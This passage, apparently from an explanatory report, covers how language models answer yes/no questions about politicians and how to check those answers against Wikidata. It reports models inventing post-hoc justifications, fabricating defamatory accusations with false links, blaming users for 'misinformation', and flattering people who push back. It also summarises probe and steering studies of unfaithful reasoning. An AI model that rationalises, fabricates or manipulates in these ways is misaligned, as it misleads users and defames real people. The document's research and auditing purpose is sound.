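Each of the last seven rows is based on fewer than 25 unfaithful pairs, and the final one on two. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 2% of the pairs were still ambiguous after filtering. All seven models have unfaithfulness rates lower than that, so ambiguous wording could explain many of their contradictions. When the researchers collected more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the conditions.

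More reasoning didn't always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave at least one "unknown" reply on 27.1% of the questions with up to 1,024 reasoning tokens, but on only 6.5% with up to 64,000. The researchers found that the model was inventing reasons for answers it had previously declined to give. Allowing "N/A" as an answer lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of fabricated justifications from 7.42% to 4.76%, but GPT-4o-mini's fell only to 12.81%, and the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning rose slightly.

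All of these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the rates don't describe current models. A low rate also doesn't prove that a model's reasons decided its answers. The test detects rationalisation only when it leads to a contradiction, so a model that picks the right answer first and then recalls the right dates to support it will pass.

### Did the models just recall different facts?

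Another possible explanation for the two film dates is that the wording of a question might change which date the model recalls, and that date might then decide the answer. In that case the date would still be false, but it would have produced the answer.

Random memory errors can't explain the pattern, because if the recalled date didn't depend on the wording, a + b would be about 1 however much the date varied. But asking whether a film came out later might make a later date more probable, and this can't be distinguished from an answer settled before the date was recalled by looking at the yes and no counts alone.

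Arcuschin and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence against recall as the full explanation:

- The models leaned consistently towards yes or no on particular types of question, and often kept the correct fact in one version while changing it in the other. This fits rationalisation, but wording that shifted recall in a consistent direction could have the same effect.
- Some models kept the facts and changed the argument. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India was south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because India is further north. With the places swapped it still answered no in 126 of 200 runs, often arguing that places on different continents couldn't be compared this way. In the median model, 18% of unfaithful pairs had a change of argument without a change of facts.
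- A simple classifier could partly predict Llama 3.3 70B's lean from its internal state before it had written any reasons. At the best of the many layers and positions tried, it explained about 67% of the variation in the share of yes answers between types of question. It predicted the lean for a type of question, not the verdict on each one.

The changes of argument are the strongest evidence, because differences in recall can't explain them. But in the median model, 52% of unfaithful pairs involved only a change of facts, and differences in recall could still explain many of those. The researchers say they haven't definitively established whether the fact or the verdict came first.

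### Leaning towards yes or no

A model's general lean towards yes or no can determine its answer before it has recalled anything about the people in the question. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks. Five models answered questions about legal texts in several wordings. When asked in English to choose between two named options, such as "valid" or "void", GPT-4o picked the second 37% of the time. When asked a yes-or-no question instead, such as "Is this clause valid?", it answered no, which meant the same thing, 63% of the time. The other four models shifted in the same direction, but there was no clear pattern in German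 or Polish.

The models seem inclined to reject the statement in the question, though Braun concludes that they favour the word "no" whatever it means. When they were asked whether they disagreed that a clause was valid, "no" meant "valid", and all five gave that answer less often than they had picked the equivalent option in the neutral version. For GPT-4o, the count fell from 2,129 to 1,476.

A tester should therefore measure each model's bias toward yes or no separately for each type of question. GPT-4, for example, usually said yes to the questions about senators and no to the questions about primes.

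### How often reasoning changes the verdict

If a model would have given the same answer without its written reasons, those reasons may have contributed little. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that models favoured before and after reasoning on multiple-choice questions, mostly about common sense and analysis. Instruction-tuned models changed their answer in 25% of cases and reasoning models in 24%. Smaller models trained on the written work of a stronger reasoning model changed theirs in 65%. When the reasoning models changed an answer, they were more likely than the instruction-tuned ones to correct a mistake.

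Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted Qwen3 reasoning models after each sentence and made them answer immediately. Qwen3-4B's answer changed at some point on only 32% of queries, and after the last change it wrote another 760 tokens on average. That share varied by task, from almost none when the model had to choose a software tool to about half on multiple-choice questions. An unchanged answer could also mean that the model checked its first choice and found nothing wrong.

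Strong initial preferences seem to affect the reasons a model gives. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) measured a model's prior belief by the probability it gave each answer without reasoning. In their main case, Mistral-7B answering common-sense questions, stronger beliefs went with shorter reasoning that explained the favoured answer and gave fewer grounds for rejecting the others. The reasoning was also more likely to support the original answer, even when that answer was wrong.

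These are correlations in three small models, but one comparison is relevant to questions about officeholders. On a set of yes-or-no questions that require background knowledge, reasoning raised Mistral's accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, and by 7.4 points when the researchers supplied the relevant facts. Llama 3 also benefited more from reasoning when given the facts, but OLMo 2 benefited slightly less. Asking a model to reason from supplied dates may therefore work better than asking it to reason from memory, though the evidence is mixed.

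### Reading the verdict before the reasons exist

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for a model's verdict in its internal state before it wrote any reasons. They tested five small Gemma and Qwen models on four kinds of yes-or-no question, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's state at the last token of the prompt. Given one question that the model would later answer yes and one that it would answer no, the probe could tell them apart at least 98% of the time for questions about anachronisms and social behaviour. It could do so 81% to 96% of the time for questions about the plausibility of sports statements.

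On logic problems, where chance is 50%, it was only 69% to 88%. Written reasoning also improved accuracy most on these problems, which suggests that the models were working out more of the answer as they wrote.

The researchers then pushed the models towards the opposite verdict by adding the probe's direction to their internal activity. This often changed the answer, and sometimes also the facts the model stated. On one sports question, a model that had correctly answered no switched to yes and claimed in support that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. This is good evidence that pushing a model towards a verdict can cause it to fabricate a justification. It is weaker evidence about ordinary answers, because the researchers kept pushing while the model wrote, including when it gave its final verdict. The method also rarely changed the answers of the one reasoning model they tried.

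Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that two reasoning models decided early whether to use a software tool. Their probes predicted the choice before the first reasoning token with a score above 90%, on the same scale as Cox and colleagues' figures. When the researchers pushed the models towards the other choice, the written reasoning often defended it. In one example, a user asked a model to play the song "Baby Shark" when its only tool was a volume control. Normally the model explained that it couldn't, but after the push its reasoning ended with a decision to set the volume to 100.

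A model can also reach its decision while reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined a model that had to decide whether to intervene. When the model reasoned first, probes could detect little about its decision until near the end of the reasoning, whereas they could detect it from the start when the model answered directly.

Question type probably explains some of the disagreement. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On questions that mainly required recall, probes could predict the final answer well before the written reasoning revealed it. On difficult multi-step science questions, the predictions started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. A question about when one well-known senator served is closer to the recall questions, so a reasoning model may well have its answer before it writes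 anything.

However, an answer that a probe can detect may not be the model's decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles in which it named wrong candidates before reaching the right one. Just before it named a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that name 97% of the time, but a matching probe for the final answer was right only 22% of the time, close to chance. A probe used partway through the reasoning may therefore detect the next name rather than the verdict. In another test, with a different model, task and probe, the final answer was easier to detect than the next name. The problem is less serious for probes used before any reasoning, when the model isn't about to name an answer, but those may still detect features of the question that make one answer likely.

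### False reasons and reasons that made no difference

A model can give a false reason, or a true one that has no effect on its answer, and these are separate faults. Suppose a user asks whether Hale was a senator in 1854, and the model gives a reason and then correctly answers no.

| Reason | It led the model to "no" | The model would have answered "no" anyway |
|---|---|---|
| "Hale was out of office from 1853 to 1855." | True, and it decided the verdict | True, but it made no difference |
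| "Hale left the Senate for good in 1850." | False, but it decided the verdict | False, and it made no difference |

The text is the same across each row, so reading the answer can't show which column applies. A public record can show that the second reason is false. To estimate whether a reason mattered, a tester has to compare the probability of the verdict v with and without the reasons r:

influence = P(v | q, r) − P(v | q)

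A reason that raises the probability of "no" from 55% to 95% has a large effect on the answer, while one written when the probability is already 94% has almost no effect. The latter may still be faithful, because the model could have used the dates it mentions internally before writing them down.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning can influence its answer without being faithful, or the reverse. They added misleading hints to questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. Some of the models trained on another model's reasoning gradually reasoned their way to the suggested answer without mentioning that the hint had affected them. The reasoning models sometimes acknowledged the hint, although their confidence in the answer was high from the start and hardly changed.

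A right answer doesn't establish that the written reasoning is faithful either. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label 1,183 pieces of written reasoning from four models. The experts judged the reasoning unfaithful in 185 of the 790 cases with a right answer (23%), and faithful in 189 of the 393 with a wrong one (48%). They couldn't observe the models' internal processes, so they relied on signs in the text, such as skipped steps, and may have missed fluent rationalisations.

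Sometimes the answer visibly doesn't match the reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues' automated judge found that in 94% of the unfaithful pairs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning, the model kept its reasoning the same but failed to reverse its yes or no. A tester who checked only the facts in such an answer could find them all true.

When the answer follows from true reasons, changing the question can help show whether those reasons decided it. Hale was in office in 1850, so a tester could ask about that year instead. If the model again answers no and changes the dates of Hale's terms to fit, the correct dates in its answer about 1854 probably didn't decide that answer.

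## What goes wrong when people ask chatbots about real politicians?

Researchers usually write test questions that have one clear answer, but ordinary users leave out the year, ask about someone who left office last month, or ask about crimes a politician may have committed. Chatbots have replied to such questions with answers that fit the wrong year, the names of former officeholders, and accusations that nobody had ever made. An invented accusation can do far more harm than an outdated name, which was at least correct once.

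### A month without a year

The user who asked ChatGPT about George Clinton also asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, "Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?" and told it to answer in one word. GPT-4.1 gave "Yes" a probability close to 100%, though Obama had left office more than eight years earlier. It gave the same answer when the user changed the month or replaced Obama with George Washington. When the user asked who ruled Germany on 7 December, the model named Adolf Hitler.

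The answer about Obama makes sense if "in December" means in any December, since he was president for eight of them, from 2009 to 2016. Most people would think the question meant last December, when he was no longer president.

Google's Gemini answered "Yes" to a question about living mammoths, and its intermediate work treated the question as whether the species ever lived through a December. When the user challenged the answer, Gemini's reply kept this reading and described it as the most direct one. The reply gave only one alternative, whether a mammoth was alive in the last December before the species died out, and never mentioned the most recent December.

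That explanation doesn't fit the answers about Germany. When the user asked whether the people ruling Germany on 7 December were Nazis, GPT-4.1 gave "yes" a probability of 100%, but for 12 December it gave only 20%. The Nazis were in power on both dates in every year from 1933 to 1944, so a model that took the question to be about any year would have said yes both times.

GPT-4.1 seems to have guessed at a particular year instead. Its answer would then be an average over the years it might have in mind:

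P(yes | q) = Σ P(y | q) × P(yes | q, y), summed over all years y

Here q is the question and P(y | q) is the weight the model gives to year y. Moving the date by five days doesn't change who was in power in any of those Decembers, so the drop from 100% to 20% would have to come from a change in those weights. The user suspected that 7 December pointed the model to 1941, when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on that date. But GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, answered "yes" about 50% of the time on both dates and much less often on 4 December, so Pearl Harbor can't fully explain the drop.

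Another user suggested that demanding a one-word answer makes a model behave as if it were taking a test. GPT-5's intermediate work gives this some support. When GPT-5 was asked about the social status of Black people in Alabama in June, its intermediate work raised the possibility that the question came from a trivia collection or a crossword, then turned to the census of June 1860. It answered "enslaved".

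James Garfield would make a useful extra case because he was president only from March to September 1881, never in December. A model that really applied the any-December reading would answer yes about Obama and no about Garfield.

This testing was informal. The first user ran few systematic comparisons and didn't ask people how they would read the questions. The one-word limit also left no room for answers to include the year they assumed. When GPT-4.1 could write a full sentence about Alabama, its answer usually made clear that it was describing the past, and the second user found GPT-5 more likely to point out the ambiguity. These models are also more than a year old. Users can avoid the problem by including the year in their questions.

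### Facts that change

Including a year in the question doesn't help if the model never learned who held the office then. Developers stop collecting training text at a date called the knowledge cutoff, often months before they release the model. Without a search tool, the model has no information about later elections or resignations. The model can also get changes shortly before the cutoff wrong, because a chancellor who served for three years will appear in far more of the text than a successor who had served for a month.

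One public set of prompts, drawn from Wikidata's "officeholder" property, shows how strongly a model can favour a former officeholder. Each prompt is an unfinished sentence. The model completed "Governor of New York is held by" with Andrew Cuomo, giving the first token of his name a probability of 95%. The accepted answers already included Kathy Hochul, who replaced him in 2021. For New Zealand's prime minister, the model gave 97% to the start of Jacinda Ardern's name, although the list included her successor, Chris Hipkins.

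In a sample of 28 answers, the model also added an unrequested start year to eight, and six of those years were right. It wrote that Paschal Donohoe had been Ireland's finance minister since 2016 and that Mahmoud Abbas had been president of the Palestinian National Authority since 2004, but Donohoe took over in 2017 and Abbas in 2005. The model had given these two years the lowest probabilities of the eight, about 37% and 72%. Eight dates are too few to establish a pattern, but a reader who saw only the text could not have known that these two were less certain.

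*MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) compared six models on facts that change over time and facts that don't. It scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words the answer shared with an accepted one, and measured confidence by the probability of the first token. The table shows two of the models. Its column for stable facts covers only facts with a single right answer.

| Model | Score, stable facts | Score, changing facts | Confidence, stable facts | Confidence, changing facts |
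|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (base) | 59.1 | 26.6 | 55% | 28% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 56.4 | 32.1 | 88% | 79% |

The base model's confidence fell by about half, roughly in line with its score. The chat version's score also fell sharply, but its confidence hardly fell. This gap was smaller in the other two instruction-tuned models. Outdated names can't fully explain the low scores, because Fierro and colleagues accepted any answer on Wikidata's list, and such lists can include former officeholders. These were small models from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

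### Did the model learn the newer name?

A model that gives an outdated name may have learned the newer one as well. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, looked for such cases among 8,746 handovers recorded in Wikidata between 2010 and 2024. The posts were head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach. They say that a model has a conflict if

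P(old | q) > P(new | q) and P(new | q, date) ≫ P(old | q, date)

where "old" and "new" are the two names and q is the question. The model favours the former officeholder when the question has no date, and strongly favours the new one when it begins with a phrase such as "As of 2024". They also required the new name to be reasonably probable after the dated question, to exclude cases where the model had hardly learned it.

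Researchers tested four small open models without instruction tuning. Of the handovers for which a model passed that check, 4.1% to 10.3% showed a conflict. The rate was highest for heads of state, at 6.6% to 23.5%. When there was a conflict, putting a date before the question recovered the newer name 61% to 81% of the time.

It is easy to read too much into that last range, since Hossain and colleagues chose these cases partly because a date made the model favour the newer name. The cases were also fairly rare. The models preferred the old name in 53% to 54% of all handovers, but even in Llama-3.1-8B, which had the most conflicts, confirmed cases made up only about 7% of all handovers. Adding a date would therefore fix only a minority of outdated answers in models like these. For most of the other outdated answers, the model had probably not learned the newer name well enough to produce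 it.

Software can't yet identify the conflicts in advance. A classifier built to do this from the model's internal state scored between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance.

### When chatbots can search the web

Most commercial chatbots can now look up who holds an office. To get the answer right, the chatbot has to run a search, find a current page and use the information on it. If each step works 95% of the time, all three succeed only about 86% of the time.

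The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested how AI assistants answer news questions in late May and early June 2025. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions. The journalists asked the assistants to use reporting from the journalists' own broadcaster where possible, then graded the answers.

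One question was "Who is the Pope?" Pope Francis had died on 21 April and Leo XIV had succeeded him, but at the end of May ChatGPT (in Swedish), Gemini and Copilot (both in Dutch) still answered Francis. ChatGPT supported its wrong answer with true statements that Francis had become pope in March 2013 and was the first Jesuit and the first Latin American in the role. Copilot called Francis the current pope and then gave the date of his death.

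Copilot must have had recent text to know that date, and it linked to the Dutch Wikipedia page on Francis. It therefore probably searched the web but failed to use what it found. ChatGPT linked to a page from the Finnish broadcaster Yle and to Wikipedia's article about Yle, which is irrelevant to the question. Gemini gave no links. A link suggests that an assistant searched but doesn't prove it, because chatbots can make up links.

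ChatGPT also told the German broadcaster DW that Olaf Scholz was German chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg was secretary general of NATO. DW reported that Friedrich Merz had replaced Scholz a month earlier and that Mark Rutte had already taken over from Stoltenberg. Gemini named a former Belgian justice minister as the current one. In an answer to Radio France, it described Donald Trump's re-election as a future possibility, while citing a White House page with the correct information.

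The journalists found significant problems with accuracy in 20% of 2,709 answers. The questions covered all kinds of news, from tariffs to an earthquake in Myanmar, so the 20% isn't an error rate for questions about officeholders. The developers have since replaced the models that the assistants ran on.

The chatbots refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. The EBU report compares this with figures from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In NewsGuard's tests of leading chatbots, the share of prompts they didn't answer fell from 31% in August 2024 to 0% in August 2025. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) notes that the share of replies with false claims rose from 18% to 35% over the same period.

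Part of that rise may come from chatbots answering questions they used to decline. Among the prompts they did answer in 2024, about 26% (18 out of 69) already drew false claims. Measured from there, the increase to 35% is much smaller, but it is still an increase. It could have happened because the newly answered questions were harder, or because web searches brought in more unreliable pages.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

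On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A few hours later, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, Wired used the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini a little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, and also asked Perplexity, an AI search service.

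ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." It added that Maduro was still in power and that the user might have been misled by sensational headlines, misinformation on social media or confusion between sanctions and military action. Although this wasn't a yes-or-no question, ChatGPT rejected its premise and then produced an explanation to fit the denial, much as a model might invent a senator to support a "yes". It had no evidence that the user had been reading misinformation.

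Perplexity also denied the capture and suggested that such claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus writes that Claude and Google's chatbot didn't make the mistake.

Wired said the errors were expected because the version of ChatGPT it used had a knowledge cutoff in September 2024. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disagrees. When researchers at Columbia's Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so they concluded that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches.

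The retest alone doesn't prove this, since there was far more news to find by 5 January. But the news was already available on the first morning, when two other chatbots got the question right. ChatGPT probably had access to web search and didn't use it. Searches cost money and take time, so chatbots use automated systems to decide which questions need one. Companies don't disclose how these systems work, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

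Perplexity's failure may have had a different cause. A spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computation on the answer. The reply stated, with no date attached, that no such invasion had taken place. Columbia Journalism Review is therefore too generous in calling the reply technically accurate because it described Maduro as president "as of late 2025".

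Gemini had similarly blamed the user in the broadcasters' test. Two NASA astronauts had spent about nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. When asked why astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that it had happened and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film.

When a question takes a claim for granted, chatbots can wrongly accept it or wrongly reject it. The models that Sathyanathan and colleagues tested often accepted false claims, while ChatGPT and Perplexity rejected a true one. Training a model to challenge its users more often could make it accept fewer false claims but reject more true ones, unless it also checks the facts.

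### A false accusation against a senator

Senator Marsha Blackburn (2025) of Tennessee wrote to Google's chief executive about Gemma, a family of Google models that developers can download and run themselves. According to her letter, Gemma answered a yes-or-no question about whether anyone had accused her of a serious crime by describing such an accusation in detail and adding links to news articles that supposedly reported it.

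The accusation was false. Blackburn wrote that nobody had ever made it, that the accuser in Gemma's story didn't exist, and that the links led to error pages or unrelated articles.

Gemma's story amounted to a "yes", though its answer didn't begin with that word. The story was set during a 1987 state senate campaign, but Blackburn's campaign was in 1998. Anyone could use election records to disprove the year. The accusation itself is harder to disprove, because no official record shows that nobody made it. Dead links are a warning sign, though old links to real articles also stop working.

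Blackburn's letter is dated 30 October 2025. At a Senate hearing the day before, she raised another false story from Gemma, about the activist Robby Starbuck. Google's vice president for government affairs, Markham Erickson, replied that hallucinations were a known issue and that the company was "working hard to mitigate them".

On 31 October, Google announced that it would remove Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try the model without downloading it. According to VentureBeat, Google said that AI Studio was a tool for developers and that the company had never intended consumers to ask Gemma factual questions. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface.

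Google also replied to Blackburn in writing. According to her Senate office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), the company argued that all large language models hallucinate and that removing Gemma from AI Studio was enough. She rejected both points. People had downloaded the model more than 200 million times, and removing it from one website did not affect those copies.

She is right about the copies, because a company can change a chatbot that runs on its own servers but can't recall a model from other people's computers. Her other argument is weaker. Gemini didn't invent an accusation when her office asked it the same question, and she took this as proof that Google knew how to prevent the problem. But Gemini is a different model that can search the web, and by then it could have found news reports explaining that the accusation was false. Its answer shows that a chatbot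 can get this question right, but not that the same safeguards would work in Gemma.

Blackburn also argued that Google's models are biased against conservatives, but two cases can't establish that. A fair test would ask the model the same question about every senator, several times each, and compare how often it invented accusations against members of each party. The test should also account for how well known each senator is, since that affects how readily models invent details.

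### The mayor who reported the bribery

Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire near Melbourne, had a similar complaint in 2023. Hood had worked for a subsidiary of Australia's central bank in the early 2000s, and he told the authorities that officials there and at a related company were paying bribes to win contracts for printing banknotes. ChatGPT falsely described him as one of the offenders. UTS (2024), an Australian university, confirms that he was the whistleblower. Hood learned of the error from constituents, according to Fortune (2023), and The Wombat Post, a local news site, reported that he had instructed lawyers to bring a defamation claim.

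Much of ChatGPT's answer about Hood was accurate. He told The Courier, a regional newspaper, that some paragraphs had the names, dates and places exactly right before the false claim appeared. Hood was connected with the scandal, but ChatGPT seems to have reversed his role. A search for his name and the scandal would have returned real articles, which a hurried reader might have taken as confirmation. Gemma's story about Blackburn, by contrast, was not based on any real event.

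Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a "concerns notice", the first formal step in an Australian defamation claim. Reports differ on how the dispute ended. The Courier reported that Hood had dropped the case. In *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case*, Panichi (2024) reported that the two sides had settled and that Hood's lawyer had confirmed OpenAI agreed to remove the false content. Both may be true, since a settlement normally ends a claim. Either way, the case ended without a ruling on whether a company is liable for what its chatbot makes up.

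Removing a false claim from a chatbot is also harder than deleting it from a website. The model doesn't store the claim as a document and may produce it again in different words. A company can retrain the model or block certain answers, but must then test many versions of the question to see whether this worked.

### Before the 2026 midterms

In May 2026, The Next Web warned that chatbots weren't ready for the US midterms that November. One of its examples was a voter asking whether a local candidate faces criminal charges, which is similar to the question Gemma got wrong about Blackburn.

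But the article's main figures come from a different kind of test. Researchers at the Tow Center gave eight AI search tools material from 200 news articles and asked them to identify each article and its source. The tools were wrong in more than 60% of 1,600 attempts. That is good evidence that they were bad at crediting the news, but it doesn't show how often they made false claims about candidates. To measure that, a tester would need to ask about the candidates themselves, including little-known ones, and check each answer against election and court records.

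### Do explanations make wrong answers more convincing?

False answers do more harm if people believe them. In a BBC survey that the EBU report cites, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, as did almost half of those under 35.

Questioning the chatbot may not help. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The model often responded with persuasion, including flattery, and did so more as they pushed back. A user who doubted Gemma's story and asked for more details might have received more invented evidence.

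Neither the survey nor the study with consultants isolates the effect of an explanation. To do that, an experiment could show one group of people a wrong "yes" by itself and another group the same "yes" with a false reason. The effect of the reason would be

P(accept | wrong verdict, false reason) − P(accept | wrong verdict)

The result could go either way, because a specific detail can make an answer look well researched, but people can also look it up. The experiment should therefore run both with and without access to a search engine, and record how many people check it.

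## How can the yes or no be checked against public records?

A tester can check most yes-or-no answers about officeholders with a short database query, but an empty result doesn't prove that the answer is no. There may have been no matching senator, or the database may not include where the senator studied. Answer keys compiled by hand also contain mistakes. The researchers' key for the senator experiment has the wrong answer to at least one question, so a correct response is scored as an error.

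### Where the records are

Wikidata is a free database that anyone can edit. It stores each fact in its own field, so programs can query it. Each person, place and office in it has a page called an item, with an identifier that starts with Q. An item contains statements, and each statement pairs a property with a value, such as "position held: United States senator". Qualifiers add details to a statement, and references give its source.

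John P. Hale's first period in the Senate could be one statement. The property is "position held", the value is "United States senator", and the qualifiers give New Hampshire, 4 March 1847 and 3 March 1853. These are the properties a tester needs most often:

| Property | Identifier | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Position held | P39 | An office, on the person's page |
| Officeholder | P1308 | A person, on the office's page |
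| Educated at | P69 | A school or university, on the person's page |
| Electoral district | P768 | The state or district, as a qualifier |
| Start time | P580 | The first day of a term, as a qualifier |
| End time | P582 | The last day of a term, as a qualifier |

A mistyped number often belongs to another property, so the query still runs and gives a wrong answer without warning. Opening the page for each identifier (for example, Property:P39) before using it helps catch this mistake.

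"Position held" on a person's entry and "officeholder" on an office's entry record the same fact, and editors sometimes update only one. "Position held" works better for senators because each statement can include the state and the dates. "Officeholder" is convenient for a post with one holder at a time, such as governor of New York.

Two more sources cover Congress. The Biographical Directory of the United States Congress is the official record of everyone who has served. Its short biographies usually mention education, and it gives each person a permanent ID. The congress-legislators files, which volunteers maintain on GitHub, list every member since 1789 with the chamber, state and dates of each term, but they don't include education.

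Suchanek points out in *On Language Models and Knowledge Bases* that people can audit and correct structured data, and that the same query always gets the same answer.

### Turning a question into a query

Zhang and colleagues asked whether New Hampshire had ever had a senator whose alma mater was the University of Pennsylvania. The answer is yes if one person meets three conditions:

1. The person held the office of US senator.
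2. The person represented New Hampshire in that office.
3. The person studied at the University of Pennsylvania.

Wikidata accepts queries in a language called SPARQL. An `ASK` query returns only true or false:

```
ASK {
  ?person wdt:P69 wd:Q49117 ;      # educated at: Pennsylvania
          p:P39 ?term .            # held some office
  ?term ps:P39 wd:Q4416090 ;       # the office: US senator
        pq:P768 wd:Q759 ;          # the district: New Hampshire
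        wikibase:rank ?rank .
  FILTER(?rank != wikibase:DeprecatedRank)
}
```

The prefix `ps:` refers to a statement's main value and `pq:` to a qualifier attached to it. The query must match the office and the state in the same statement. Matching "senator" and "South Carolina" separately would wrongly include Robert Goodloe Harper, who represented South Carolina in the House and Maryland in the Senate. The last line leaves out statements that editors have marked as wrong but kept on the page.

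If Wikidata agrees with the researchers' answer key, the query returns false, and GPT-4's "yes" has no support. But a faulty query can also return false, so the tester should run it once with a university that ought to match. Hale graduated from Bowdoin College, so the query should return true with Bowdoin's identifier in place of the University of Pennsylvania's. If it doesn't, Wikidata's editors may have entered the state differently, or Hale's page may not list his education.

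A result of true also needs checking. The tester can replace `ASK` with `SELECT ?person` to list the people who match, then look at the references for each one.

### Adding a date

Suppose a user asks whether David Stone of North Carolina was a US senator on 1 July 1810. Stone served twice. His first period ran from 4 March 1801 until he resigned in about February 1807, according to Infoplease's *David STONE, Congress, NC (1770-1818)*, which copies his entry in the Biographical Directory. His second ran from 4 March 1813 to 24 December 1814. A term covers day d only if

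start ≤ d ≤ end

and neither of Stone's terms covers July 1810, when he was governor of North Carolina. The query uses his ID in the Biographical Directory, S000955, instead of his name:

```
ASK {
  BIND("1810-07-01T00:00:00Z"^^xsd:dateTime AS ?day)
  ?person wdt:P1157 "S000955" ;    # ID in the Biographical Directory
          p:P39 ?term .
  ?term ps:P39 wd:Q4416090 ;
        pq:P580 ?start ;
        wikibase:rank ?rank .
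  OPTIONAL { ?term pq:P582 ?end }
  FILTER(?rank != wikibase:DeprecatedRank)
  FILTER(?start <= ?day && (!BOUND(?end) || ?end >= ?day))
}
```

The query should return false, so a model that answered yes was wrong. The `OPTIONAL` line is there for people still in office, who have no end date. It also makes the query treat somebody who left office in 1814 as still serving if an editor forgot to enter the end date.

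The date in the question has to be compared with each term separately. The Candidate's *David Stone* gives his Senate service as 1801–1815. This joins the two periods and would produce a false yes for 1810. The 1815 probably comes from the end of the Congress that Stone left early. North Carolina History Project's *David Stone (1770-1818)* starts his second period in 1812, a year earlier than the directory does. That difference would affect a question about December 1812, but not one about 1810.

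Dates that give only a year can make the query return a wrong answer. If an editor enters the end of a term as "1807", this query, which uses the simple form of the date, reads it as 1 January 1807. It would then return false for 20 January 1807, when Stone was still a senator. A tester can avoid this by comparing only the years when the record gives only a year, and answering "unknown" when the two years match.

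### When the query finds nothing

Wikidata is open-world data, so a fact missing from it may still be true. A page that lists one university may leave out another. Hale could have studied law in Pennsylvania even if his page lists only Bowdoin.

A tester can use the following rule:

- If the records contain a match and its references hold up, the answer is yes.
- If they contain no match and are complete for every fact in the question, the answer is no.
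- If they contain no match and may be incomplete, the answer is unknown.

Records of who served in the US Senate, and when, are complete enough to support a no, but records of where senators studied often aren't. A result of false is therefore good evidence for a no on the question about Stone in 1810. If the question about New Hampshire and Pennsylvania returns false, the tester still has to take the full list of New Hampshire's senators from the congress-legislators files and read a biography of each one to establish a no. If any biography leaves out part of a senator's education, the answer stays unknown.

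The strength of an empty result depends on how complete the records are. Let π be the chance beforehand that the true answer is yes, and c the chance that the database would show the match if there were one. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that the answer is yes anyway is

P(yes | no match) = π(1 − c) / (π(1 − c) + 1 − π)

Suppose π is 20%. The remaining chance of a yes is about 0.2% if c is 99%, as it might be for Senate service, about 5% if c is 80%, and about 11% if c is 50%. If each of a few hundred questions had a 5% chance of a wrong answer in the key, the key would contain quite a few mistakes.

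An empty answer is sometimes correct. In *Navigating Nulls, Numbers and Numerous Entities*, Das, Fathallah and Obretincheva used test questions from Wikidata, some of which had no answer. For example, Iceland has no land borders, and a living person has no city of death. Their first version, which used a small Llama model, gave 173 empty answers when the answer key had 97. Wikidata editors can enter "no value" to state that nothing exists, which is different from leaving the field blank. A test that treats every blank as "none" will mark some correct answers wrong.

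### Matching names, colleges and offices

Before running a query, a tester has to find the right Wikidata item for each name. Zhang, Reklos and colleagues (2023) studied this step in *Using Large Language Models for Knowledge Engineering (LLMKE)*. They asked GPT models for 21 kinds of facts and searched Wikidata for each answer. Always taking the first search result led to matching mistakes in 13 of the 21 kinds. In questions about chemical compounds, for example, the search matched "mercury" to the planet. Better matching, based partly on the items' descriptions, raised GPT-4's score on plain questions from 0.632 to 0.661 out of 1.

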